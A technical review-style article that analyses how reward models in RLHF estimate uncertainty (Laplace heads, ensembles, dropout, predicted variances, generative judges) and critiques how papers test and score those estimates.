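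If the developer averages the loss over $n$ comparisons and adds a penalty with coefficient $\lambda$, the matching prior term in $H$ is $n\lambda I$, not $\lambda I$. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work on active learning and leaves out the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$, because they change whenever the weights do and would require recalculating the whole sum. These factors never exceed 0.25, so the simplified matrix overstates the information in each comparison at least fourfold. For 100 even matches, the standard deviation of the accuracy weight is 0.10 instead of 0.20. A single scaling factor can't fully correct this, because the overstatement grows with the margin, reaching a factor of 22 at a margin of 3.

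The normal approximation itself is poor when data are scarce. For the three unanimous votes discussed earlier, with a uniform prior on the preference probability, the margin has a posterior mean of 1.83 and a standard deviation of 1.39. The Laplace approximation centres on the mode and gives a mean of 1.39 and a standard deviation of 1.12. It misses the long tail of large margins that three votes can't rule out.

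### Two uncertain scores and a certain margin

Suppose annotators have judged the 100 pairs that differed only in accuracy, so that $H=\mathrm{diag}(26,1)$, and the fitted weights are 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for formality. Two new responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, so they are equally formal but the first is more accurate. Their scores are 1.3 and 0.5.

The standard deviation of the first score is $\sqrt{1/26+1}$, or 1.02, and that of the second is 1.00. Almost all of this comes from the unknown weight on formality, which affects both scores equally. The feature difference is $(1,0)$, so the margin of 0.8 has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{1/26}$, or 0.20. The covariance between the scores accounts for the discrepancy:

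$$\mathrm{Var}[r_1-r_2]=\mathrm{Var}[r_1]+\mathrm{Var}[r_2]-2\,\mathrm{Cov}[r_1,r_2]=1.038+1-2=0.038.$$

A developer who stores only a score and a standard deviation for each response has thrown the covariance away. The 95 percent interval for the comparison then depends heavily on how the developer combines the two:

| Method | Interval for the margin | Implied preference probability |
|---|---|---|
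| Uncertainty of the margin itself | 0.42 to 1.18 | 60% to 77% |
| Adding the two variances | −2.0 to 3.6 | 12% to 97% |
| Highest score of one minus lowest score of the other | −3.2 to 4.8 | 4% to 99% |

*RewardUQ* uses the last method to bound preference probabilities, and it counts a prediction as confident only if the two score intervals don't overlap. In this example the intervals overlap almost completely, even though the posterior probability that the first response has the higher reward is above 99.99 percent.

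Adding the variances of the two scores can make the margin's interval too wide or too narrow, whereas subtracting endpoints can only make it too wide. For example, if one response is formal and the other informal, with features $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, each score has a standard deviation of 1 and the margin has a standard deviation of 2, but adding the variances gives 1.41.

The correct calculation applies the same formula to the difference between the embeddings, which takes almost no extra computation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does this for a group of responses to one prompt. Its policy optimization uses each response's advantage, meaning its score minus the group average, so the paper computes the standard deviation from the response's embedding minus the group's average embedding. For the two responses above, the advantages are 0.4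 and −0.4, each with a standard deviation of about 0.10, so the chance that either sign is wrong is tiny. Using the uncertainty of the scores instead would put that chance at about 35 percent.

### What a frozen embedding leaves out

The posterior covers only the weights of the head and treats the embedding as exact. Like an ensemble of small heads, it therefore misses any difference between responses that the embedding does not capture. If two responses have the same embedding, the posterior gives them a margin of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.

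Unfamiliar text may not produce a large uncertainty either. The prior limits the standard deviation of a score to $\lVert z\rVert/\sqrt\lambda$. Many language models normalize their final embedding so that its length varies little, so this limit is about the same for gibberish as for ordinary text. If the network maps gibberish close to the embeddings of ordinary answers, the uncertainty will be low.

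*RewardUQ* found that this dependence matters in practice. When both started from Qwen3, a general-purpose language model, methods with a frozen embedding did worse than methods that trained the deeper layers. The frozen-embedding methods improved significantly when the embedding came from a Qwen3 model already trained as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. But $H$ counts only the head's training data, so it leaves out those 26 million pairs, and the reported uncertainty doesn't include any bias they introduced into the embedding.

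### Confidence intervals when annotators differ

Classical statistics leads to nearly the same formula without a prior. Liu and colleagues, who estimate annotators' reliability together with the reward, prove that the error of an estimated score is approximately normal when the number of comparisons $n$ is large. Its variance is

$$\frac{\phi^\top S^2\phi}{n},$$

where $\phi$ is the frozen embedding of the response and $S^2$ is the inverse of the information per comparison. Before inverting, they subtract the information that the data use up on the reliability parameters. This makes the intervals wider than if everyone's reliability were known.

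Their proof assumes a linear reward and coverage in every direction. It also assumes that the number of features stays fixed as the data grow, that the reliability and reward estimates interact only weakly, and that the fitting algorithm starts close to the true values.

In simulations that met the modelling assumptions and used three reward features, the method's nominal 95 percent intervals for the reward contained the true value 92 to 94 percent of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95 percent of the time with 600. The real application was much harder, with about 17 comparisons per feature, against 200 in the largest simulation. Liu and colleagues used 2,048 features from OPT-1.3B, a language model Meta released in 2022, and trained on about 34,000 comparisons. Nobody knows the true rewards of real responses, so the coverage of the intervals in this application remains untested.

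To compare two responses, Liu and colleagues add the variances of their scores, reasoning that two different language models wrote the responses independently. But both scores depend on the same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated no matter who wrote the responses. In one example, two film reviews score 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference runs from −1.14 to 1.18. In another, two cocktail recipes score 1.445 and −0.101, and the interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The two intervals have nearly identical widths, as one would expect if a component common to all responses dominates the variances, though two examples can't establish this.

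Intervals that are too wide turn real differences into ties. Liu and colleagues compared the answers of Zephyr-7B and Dolly-7B, two open language models from 2023, on 805 prompts and counted a tie whenever the interval included zero. Zephyr's win rate was 50.4 percent, or only six more clear wins than clear losses. Liu and colleagues present the comparison to demonstrate the method and don't claim that either model is better. A weak reward model could also have produced this result.

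They also tested the intervals in best-of-$n$ sampling, by choosing the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest score. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model evaluated the chosen responses. With 40 candidates, the average reward from this model was 299.8 for the lower bound and 294.7 for the plain score. Across four versions of best-of-$n$ and five numbers of candidates, the lower bound did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, usually by 2 percent or less. With either rule, the reward from the separate model still fell by about 17 percent between 40 and 128 candidates.

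### From the head to the adapters

Yang and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation to low-rank adapters, the small trainable matrices inside an otherwise frozen network. The score is not linear in these weights, so they use a linear approximation around the trained values:

$$r_\theta(x,y)\approx r_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}}(x,y)+g(x,y)^\top(\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}}).$$

The variance of the score is $g^\top H^{-1}g$, where $g$, the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights, replaces the embedding. Because the adapters change the network's internal computation, this variance reflects some uncertainty about how the network forms its features, as well as how the head weights them.

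The additional coverage requires computing a gradient as well as a score for each response. A full curvature matrix for the 65,536 parameters of a single rank-8 adapter would have 4.3 billion entries, so larger models need a compressed version. Because the linear approximation holds only near the trained weights and the pretrained weights stay fixed, the method can't detect the disagreement between pretraining seeds that Eisenstein and colleagues measured.

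Yang and colleagues tested it in 2024 on their 70-million-parameter reward model, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of quality. The policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which let them study best-of-$n$ sampling up to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16.

When responses were selected only by the 70-million-parameter model's score, their true quality, as measured by the larger model, eventually fell as $n$ grew. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance from each score improved the results considerably. The average penalty on the selected responses grew with $n$, as expected if selection favours uncertain responses. Penalizing the variance was perhaps slightly better than penalizing the standard deviation at small $n$. Conventional ensembles also clearly beat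 the single model, and ensembles whose members each had a Laplace approximation did better still.

The setting was favourable, since one model's consistent judgments replaced those of disagreeing people, and the models were tiny. The rule for combining the ensemble also takes no account of whether its members agree. It averages their scores, and it calculates the combined variance by adding up their individual variances and dividing by the square of their number, as if their errors were independent. If every member in the earlier five-member example reported a standard deviation of 1, the combined standard deviation would be 0.45 both for response A, on which they agreed, and for response B, on which their scores ranged from −1.0 to 4.0.

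### Dropout at inference

Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero during training to discourage the network from relying on any one of them. If dropout stays on after training, the reward model gives a different score each time it scores the same response, and the standard deviation of those scores can serve as an uncertainty estimate. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani argued in 2016 that this approximates Bayesian inference.

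*RewardUQ* tests a version of dropout for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The implicit reward for a response depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the reference model does. The method applies dropout to the embedding just before the final layer, so the developer can run the rest of the network once and repeat only the final layer with different random masks. Because training still updates the full model, *RewardUQ* limited this method to models with up to 4 billion parameters.

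A linear head shows what the spread measures. If dropout removes each feature with probability $q$ and scales up the remaining ones to compensate, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j\theta_j^2z_j^2.$$

The formula depends on the weights and the features but not on the number of comparisons. With $q=0.1$ and a weight of 0.8, the accuracy feature contributes a standard deviation of 0.27 after either 100 or 10,100 comparisons, whereas the posterior standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.02. A feature whose weight stayed at zero for lack of data contributes nothing, even though its weight is the most uncertain. This calculation ignores how training with dropout changes a deep network's weights, and a developer can tune $q$ on held-out data. But with a fixed $q$, the spread is not guaranteed to shrink as the data grows.

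### Predicted variances and quantiles

A reward model can also output its own uncertainty. The model of Lou and colleagues, called URM, has 8 billion parameters and learns from ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. For each attribute it predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. One of their two training methods fits a normal distribution to the ratings $R$ by minimizing

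$$\log s+\frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2s^2}.$$

The best value of $s^2$ is the average squared distance between the ratings and $\mu$. If half of all annotators rate a kind of response 2 and the other half rate it 4, the best prediction is a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. That remains true after 100,000 ratings, so the variance is aleatoric. The predicted variance can also include systematic errors in $\mu$ on the training data. For an unfamiliar response, the network extrapolates the variance just as it extrapolates the mean, and the loss does not train it to predict a large one.

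The other training method draws a random score from the predicted distribution and penalizes its squared distance from the rating. Averaged over the random draws, this loss is $(\mu-R)^2+s^2$, which is lowest when $s$ is zero. It therefore pushes the predicted variance down even where annotators disagree. This version was 92.9 percent accurate on RewardBench, against 91.7 percent for the version that fits the distribution, but RewardBench accuracy does not measure whether $s$ is right.

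Other developers predict a variance from preference comparisons alone, as in the Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM, 2025). Comparisons make the variance harder to identify because a noisier reward and a smaller margin have similar effects. By MacKay's approximation, a mean margin of 2 with a standard deviation of 3 predicts the same 72 percent preference as a margin of 0.94 with no noise. More labels on that pair alone can't distinguish the two explanations, so the network has to rely on features the pair shares with other pairs.

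Lou and colleagues also describe a 2024 model by Nicolai Dorka that predicts quantiles of the rating distribution, such as the values below which 10 and 90 percent of ratings fall. For the annotators who rate 2 or 4, those quantiles are 2 and 4, which shows that the annotators are divided. A normal distribution with a mean of 3 wrongly suggests that most of them would choose a rating near 3. Quantiles describe disagreement better, but with more data they still converge to the spread of the ratings, as a predicted variance does.

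To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues train three URMs with different random seeds and take the largest gap between any two of their scores. Like any ensemble, this requires training and running several models, and it misses errors they share. The gap also tends to grow with the number of models. For independent normal scores, it averages 1.7 standard deviations with three models and 2.3 with five. If each score is a random draw from a predicted distribution, even identical models will give different scores, so the comparison should use the predicted means.

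*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) represents both kinds of uncertainty in a single model. A random internal representation of each response accounts for ambiguity in people's preferences, and a distribution over the last layer's weights accounts for epistemic uncertainty.

### Learning a posterior from demonstrations

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a network to output a posterior directly. The network reads a few example comparisons in its prompt, which demonstrate what the user prefers, and then assesses a new pair. Its output is a beta distribution over the probability that the user prefers the first response, with mean $\mu$, concentration $\tau$ and variance

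$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\tau+1}.$$

Updating a uniform prior on $k$ votes gives a beta distribution with a concentration of $k+2$, so a concentration of 12 corresponds to the confidence that ten votes would give.

The training loss rewards the network for assigning high probability to the observed choice, and penalizes it for moving away from the uniform distribution. The penalty has a weight of $\lambda/N$ for $N$ demonstrations, where $\lambda$ is now a setting of this method and not the prior precision. Hong and colleagues prove that if $\mu$ and $\tau$ could take any value for each comparison, the loss would be lowest at

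$$\tau=2+\frac{N}{\lambda}.$$

With 8 demonstrations and the chosen $\lambda$ of 0.1, the target concentration is 82. The loss thus encourages the network to be as confident after one observed choice as it should be after 80 votes. If annotators disagree about the pair, the best mean changes but the best concentration is still 82.

So the target depends on how many demonstrations the prompt contains, but not on whether they are relevant or how many training comparisons resembled the new pair. The target confidence about a legal answer is higher with sixteen cooking demonstrations than with eight legal ones. A real network won't match the target exactly, and the deviations might carry some information about how familiar the new pair is, but the loss doesn't train the network to provide it.

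The means are more useful. Hong and colleagues trained the method on language models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. On RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, the 4-billion-parameter version's average accuracy rose from 60.5 percent with one demonstration to 70.8 percent with 64. An ordinary reward model, which needs no demonstrations, scored 70.2 percent. To test calibration, they reversed the labels of some demonstrations and checked how often the model's choices followed the reversed preference. Ideally, if 30 percent of the demonstrations were reversed, 30 percent of the choices would follow the reversed preference. The average deviation from this ideal fell from 9.9 percentage points with 8 demonstrations to 7.6 with 64. The model's choices depend only on $\mu$, so this test would not detect even a completely wrong $\tau$.

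The method needs only one network, but every assessment has to process the demonstrations too. With 64 demonstrations, that means reading 128 additional responses.

### Repeated verdicts from a generative judge

Some reward models are generative judges, language models that write an assessment of two responses and then a verdict. A developer can sample many verdicts on the same pair and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. If a judge prefers the first response in 60 of 100 samples, the developer can estimate the judge's probability of that verdict as 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.05. Taking 10,000 samples would reduce the standard error to about 0.005 but would not show whether 0.6 is the right probability.

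This follows from the variance decomposition. All the samples come from one set of weights $\theta$, so their variance estimates $p_\theta(1-p_\theta)$. The epistemic term is the variance of $p_\theta$ over plausible weights, which sampling from a single judge can't measure. The spread also need not match disagreement among people, since it depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. If the verdict is a single word, halving the temperature turns a probability of 0.6 into 0.69, and a temperature of zero turns it into 1.

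There is still a reasonable case for sampling, because different samples can follow different lines of reasoning, and a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge may reach conflicting conclusions more often. With suitable training, the judge's verdict frequencies might match the true uncertainty of its predictions. But this would be total uncertainty, so the judge would split its verdicts evenly both on pair A, a well-established tie, and on pair B, which nobody had judged.

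There is little direct evidence about judges, and the closest comes from work on reasoning problems, where systems sample several solutions and vote on the answer. In their survey of uncertainty in language models, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report that confidence measures that match average accuracy well often fail to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. They also warn that weighting votes by poorly calibrated confidence can amplify errors. Hong and colleagues included a 4-billion-parameter generative judge in their test with reversed demonstrations, and its choices followed the mixture of preferences less closely than their own model's did. However, they measured one verdict rate across many pairs, not the spread of repeated verdicts on each pair.

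Measuring epistemic uncertainty would require several judges with different training. Suppose five such judges prefer the first response with probabilities 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.25. Their average is 0.6, the same as for the single judge, so pooled verdicts would split 60 to 40 in both cases. But disagreement between the judges now accounts for 0.085 of the total variance of 0.24.

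## Testing whether the uncertainty estimates are right

Nobody observes the true reward of a response. If a reward model gives a response a score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, checking that standard deviation would require knowing how far the score is from the true reward. Annotators supply only choices, and one choice reveals little about how likely the annotator was to make it. Comparing scores within an ensemble doesn't reveal errors that all its members share. Researchers therefore test something they can observe, such as how well predicted probabilities match annotators' choices, or they replace the annotators with a model whose choice probabilities they know.

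### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The tester sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by predicted probability and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|f_m-\bar p_m\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\bar p_m$ is their average, and $f_m$ is the share of those comparisons that the first response won. Suppose 600 predictions average 0.6 and the first response wins 65 percent of the time, while 400 predictions average 0.9 and it wins 80 percent of the time. The ECE is then $0.6\times0.05+0.4\times0.10=0.07$.

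The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the number of bins. *RewardUQ* enters each pair in both orders because the order of the responses is arbitrary. With only one bin, the average prediction and the observed frequency would then both be 0.5, so every reward model would have an ECE of zero. With many bins, each contains few comparisons, so chance produces gaps between the predictions and the observed frequencies. With ten equally filled bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.02 on 1,000 pairs and about 0.002 on 100,000.

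For such reasons, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of language models that act as judges, uses ECE only as a secondary measure. One of its main measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is 1 or 0. If half the labels are 1, a model that always predicts 0.5 has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. A model that always predicts 0.9 and is right nine times in ten also has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.09.

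Neither measure tests the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Both treat a prediction of 0.5 the same way for pair A, the well-established tie, and for pair B, which nobody had judged.

### Testing the bounds

To test the epistemic part, *RewardUQ* turns each uncertainty estimate into an interval around the score and derives a lower and an upper bound for each preference probability. It then computes a one-sided calibration error for the bounds:

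$$\mathrm{EBCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\max\big(\bar\ell_m-f_m,\;0\big).$$

Here the bins group the lower bounds, and $\bar\ell_m$ is the average lower bound in bin $m$. If the lower bounds in a bin average 0.70 and the first response wins 62 percent of the time, the bin's error is 0.08. If they average 0.30 and the win rate is the same, the error is zero. The upper bounds don't need a separate error measure, because an upper bound for one order of a pair gives a lower bound for the other order.

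A reward model with infinitely wide intervals passes this test, even though its bounds are useless. The lower bound is always 0 and the upper bound is always 1, so every frequency falls between them.

Intervals that are much too narrow can also pass the test. If the intervals have zero width, the lower bound equals the prediction, and the test counts only overestimates. Every overestimate with the responses in one order is an underestimate in the other, so the EBCE is exactly half the ECE. A model that reports no uncertainty therefore scores well if its average predictions are good.

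Errors can also cancel within a bin. In the earlier example of cooking and legal pairs, predictions of 0.7 were right only on average. Bounds of 0.65 and 0.75 would exclude the true probability for every pair, yet the EBCE would be zero.

### Confident or unconfident, right or wrong

Another set of measures does depend on the width of the intervals. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the score intervals of the two responses don't overlap, and true if the annotator preferred the response with the higher score. Crossing the two distinctions gives four rates. Suppose a model is right on 100 of 110 comparisons and confident on 42:

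| | Confident | Unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 (confident true rate, 36%) | 60 (unconfident true rate, 55%) |
| Wrong | 2 (confident false rate, 2%) | 8 (unconfident false rate, 7%) |

The model is right on 95 percent of the comparisons where it is confident and on 88 percent of the others, so its uncertainty is somewhat informative. A model with infinitely wide intervals would never be confident, so both confident rates would be zero.

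Even the true reward function can't predict every label, so a high confident false rate doesn't necessarily mean that the intervals are too narrow. If the true margin between two responses were 1, and a reward model had learned it exactly with a very narrow interval, 27 percent of the labels for that pair would still count as confident errors. With unlimited data and a correct model, every pair except exact ties would become confident, and the confident false rate would equal the rate at which annotators pick the worse response.

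### An oracle with known probabilities

Gleave and Irving (2022) constructed a ground truth because none was available. They used small versions of DeepMind's language model Gopher, with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on another 51,000. They also used 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles to test the models on unfamiliar text. Each ensemble member started with its own random last layer and trained on a random half of the training comparisons.

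The ensembles' predicted probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with the size of the model and of the dataset. But the uncertainty estimates were no help in deciding which comparisons to label. In this test, the 417-million-parameter ensemble started with no labels and could reveal 4,096. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one that seemed most informative. Gleave and Irving tried several rules for this choice:

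- Uncertainty sampling takes the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5.
- Maximum variance takes the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities differ most.
- Thompson sampling picks an ensemble member at random and takes the item to which that member gives the highest reward.

Over five training seeds, no selection rule improved accuracy significantly over choosing at random. Gleave and Irving conjecture that uncertainty sampling fails because it selects the pairs on which people disagree, whose labels are mostly noise. Maximum variance should avoid that problem because it uses only the epistemic part of the uncertainty, but it did no better.

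To test whether the variance itself was at fault, they trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it as an oracle labeller. They sampled labels from the oracle's predicted probabilities and trained new ensembles on them, so they knew the true probability for every comparison. They measured an ensemble's error on each comparison by the KL divergence between its predicted probabilities and the oracle's. Then they computed the Spearman correlation between error and estimated uncertainty, which is 1 if both rank the comparisons in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

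The correlation between estimated uncertainty and error was 0.25 for an ensemble of 3 and 0.36 for an ensemble of 42, the best result in the study. Larger models had modestly higher correlations, and resampling the data made no significant difference. If uncertainty and error are jointly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.36 means that, of two random comparisons, the one with the higher estimated uncertainty also has the larger error about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

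Gleave and Irving's suspicion about the shared pretrained model, mentioned earlier, is that fine-tuning keeps the ensemble members too close to each other. Fine-tuning needs few labels because each reward model stays close to the pretrained one, but this also makes the members similar. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several language models, and speculate that ensembles with thousands of members might be good enough.

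The variance estimate is noisy when an ensemble has few members. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of a variance computed from $K$ normally distributed scores as $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is 100 percent for 3 members, 71 percent for 5 and 22 percent for 42. Noise may therefore explain much of the weakness of the smallest ensembles, but probably not that of the largest. This supports the view that the members were too similar.

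The correlation of 0.36 is not as bad as it looks, however. Gleave and Irving say that the estimates explain at most 13 percent of the variance in error, but even perfect estimates would explain far less than 100 percent. A standard deviation gives the typical size of an error, and the actual error on a particular pair can be tiny by chance. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, and their true standard deviations typically differ from one another by a factor of about 1.6. The correlation between the logarithm of the true standard deviation and the logarithm of the actual error's size is then only about 0.41. If the typical factor is 2.7, the correlation is 0.67.

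Judging the quality of the ensembles requires knowing how much the true uncertainty varied between comparisons, which is hard to establish. If it varied little, even a perfect estimate would have correlated weakly with error and done little to help active learning. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that they studied only summarization, where random selection may be hard to beat, and that their methods could choose only among existing pairs of summaries.

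### Four methods on larger models

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, tested much larger models. It compared an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen language model, an ensemble of 8 low-rank adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and a Bayesian linear head. The base models were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that another developer had already tuned as reward models. *RewardUQ* tested the adapter ensemble and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

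The researchers chose learning rates and other settings using the preference dataset UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training pairs and 1,000 validation pairs. They repeated the training on the 77,000 Skywork pairs and on a dataset of about 273,000 pairs made for the language model Tulu 3. All final results come from RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

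The choice and size of the base model mattered most. A reward-tuned base, whose benefit was already described for frozen embeddings, improved both accuracy and the confident true rate. The Bayesian head had the highest overall score in most settings but scored lower than the ensemble of small heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. As models grew, the confident true rate rose faster than the confident false rate fell.

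The bounds mostly held. On RewardBench the EBCE typically stayed below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. The researchers suggest that the larger model had overfitted.

They did not optimize a policy with any of these reward models, arguing that reinforcement learning introduces other variables that would obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Leaving it out makes the methods easier to compare, but a method that does well on RewardBench might still fail on the responses of an optimized policy.

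### A ranking score that favours narrow intervals

To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* combines the counts of right predictions $T$, wrong predictions $F$, confident right predictions $CT$ and confident wrong predictions $CF$ into one score:

$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha=\frac{CT}{T+\alpha F}-\frac{CF}{F+\alpha T}.$$

With $\alpha=0$, this score is the share of right predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident. With $\alpha=1$, it is the confident true rate minus the confident false rate, which gives more weight to accuracy. The published rankings use $\alpha=0.2$ as a compromise.

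Consider the model above, with 100 right and 10 wrong predictions, of which 40 and 2 are confident. The paper uses these counts to illustrate the score at $\alpha=0$. The comparison below, with an equally accurate model that is confident about everything, is arithmetic from the formula and not a result from the paper:

| | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.2$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident on 40 right and 2 wrong | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
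| Confident on all 110 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

At the published setting, the model that always gives zero uncertainty scores about twice as high as the other model, although its uncertainty estimates are useless. It scores higher only when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.03.

This happens because of how heavily the score penalizes a confident mistake. At $\alpha=0.2$, each confident right prediction adds $1/102$ and each confident wrong one subtracts $1/30$, so one mistake cancels 3.4 right predictions. Becoming confident about a group of comparisons therefore raises the score whenever the model is right on more than 77 percent of them. The model was right on 88 percent of the comparisons where it was unconfident, so being unconfident about them lowered its score. That penalty might suit some uses, but a developer who accepts labels automatically may want confident predictions to be right far more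 than 77 percent of the time.

Before ranking, *RewardUQ* discards training settings that exceed an ECE of 0.05 or an EBCE of 0.01 on the UltraFeedback validation set. This excludes models whose predictions are badly overconfident, but a model with zero-width intervals can still pass. Its EBCE is half its ECE, so it meets both limits if its ECE is below 0.02. With only 1,000 validation pairs, chance alone produces an ECE of about that size, so whether such a model passed would depend largely on luck.

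The thresholds also apply only when choosing settings, not to the final results on RewardBench, where the errors are often larger. Among the settings that pass, the ranking score can still give a higher rank to those with narrower intervals.

The comparison between methods has a similar problem. The intervals extend two standard deviations on each side for the ensemble of small heads and for dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head. Even if the Bayesian head's posterior were exactly normal and correct, this interval would contain the true score only 38 percent of the time. Part of the Bayesian head's lead may therefore come from the choice of multiplier. The separate confident true and confident false rates, which the paper also plots, are safer evidence than the combined score. The researchers caution that the combined score involves trade-offs and may not capture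 everything that matters in later use.

### Errors on the most certain half

A tester can avoid choosing an interval width by using only the order of the uncertainty estimates. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted test responses by estimated uncertainty and kept the most certain half. They measured the error in that half by comparing the reward models' predicted ratings, such as helpfulness scores, directly with the actual ratings. They tested a dozen existing methods and one of their own on three datasets, using the same Llama 3 reward model as the base for every method.

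On every dataset, each method had a lower squared error on the half of the examples it was most certain about than an ordinary reward model had on a random half. On UltraFeedback, for instance, the error was 1.48 for the ordinary model, 0.95 for dropout, 0.47 for an ensemble and 0.38 for the researchers' own method, which predicts quantiles and adjusts its intervals on held-out data.

Much of the ensemble's improvement came from selecting responses whose ratings varied less. The published figures imply a rating variance of about 3.4 in the random half and 1.3 in the ensemble's most certain half. The share of variance the predictions left unexplained fell only from 44 to 37 percent. Each method also made its own predictions, so a lower error can reflect more accurate predictions as well as a better ranking of responses by certainty.

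This test also measures total uncertainty. Responses on which raters agree are easier to predict, so a method could do well by identifying only those responses, without estimating epistemic uncertainty at all. The test responses came from the same datasets as the training responses, and Pan and colleagues warn that a severe distribution shift during policy optimization could make their estimates less reliable.

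### Tests on unfamiliar data

Process reward models allow a more direct check. These models estimate the probability that a partly finished solution to a mathematics problem will lead to the right answer. A tester can estimate the true probability by having a language model finish the solution many times and counting how often it succeeds. This check doesn't work for preferences about style or tone, where there are no correct answers to count. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) compared the estimates of several process reward models with measured success rates and found that the estimates were consistently too high, particularly when a weaker language model was solving the problem. Standard methods for correcting the probabilities did poorly on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, which were unlike the data used for the correction. The paper's own method, which fine-tunes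 the reward model, removed most of the bias.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested an epistemic uncertainty estimate under distribution shift. Their reward model, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, reads both responses together and predicts the margin between them, so it has no arbitrary constant for each prompt. They trained it on only 6,766 preference pairs. Its uncertainty estimate comes from a last-layer posterior much like that of the Bayesian linear head, with added constraints on the network meant to keep unfamiliar inputs far from familiar ones.

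The estimated uncertainty was higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on data like the training set. The pairs in RM-Bench differ subtly in content and strongly in style. Accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. This relationship was highly statistically significant, but the reported p-values and test-set sizes imply a rank correlation of only about −0.2 between uncertainty and being right on a given pair.

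Xu and colleagues then sent the most uncertain pairs to a stronger but slower judge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They compared the resulting accuracy with that from sending the same number of random pairs:

| Test set | Share sent to the judge | Reward model alone | Random pairs sent | Uncertain pairs sent | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
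| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, using uncertainty to choose which pairs went to the judge gave 86 percent of the gain from sending every pair, with less than half the calls. On RM-Bench, it gave 69 percent. The advantage over choosing pairs at random was much smaller when few pairs went to the judge. It was 0.2 percentage points when 2 percent of RM-Bench pairs did.

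This is good evidence that the estimate is useful on unfamiliar data, but the estimate may mostly have distinguished between topics. The judge was 36 percentage points more accurate than the reward model on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs but less than one point more accurate on its safety pairs, so sending all the mathematics pairs to the judge first would also have beaten random choice. To show that the estimate separates right from wrong predictions within a topic, a test would have to send the same number of pairs from each topic whether it chose them by uncertainty or at random.

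A small margin is another easily computed signal for deciding which prompts to reassess. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested it on language-model judges rather than trained reward models. When a quarter of the 500 prompts could be reassessed, choosing them by margin captured 5 percent of the best possible gain, while choosing them by the width of the judge's own stated 95 percent interval captured 26 percent. The paper explains that a small margin mixes uncertainty with the difficulty of the prompt.

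### What a convincing test would need

Sorting and routing tests check only the order of the uncertainty estimates, so the results would be the same if every estimate were ten times too large. The size of the estimates matters when a developer subtracts a penalty based on them from the score. Hahami and colleagues derive a penalty for normally distributed rewards that is proportional to the variance, so a standard deviation half the correct size gives a quarter of the correct penalty.

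Checking the size requires more than one label per pair. Suppose two annotators, drawn independently from the same population, judge a pair for which the reward model predicts $\hat p$ and the true probability is $p$. With $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ as their labels,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_1-\hat p)(Y_2-\hat p)\big]=(p-\hat p)^2.$$

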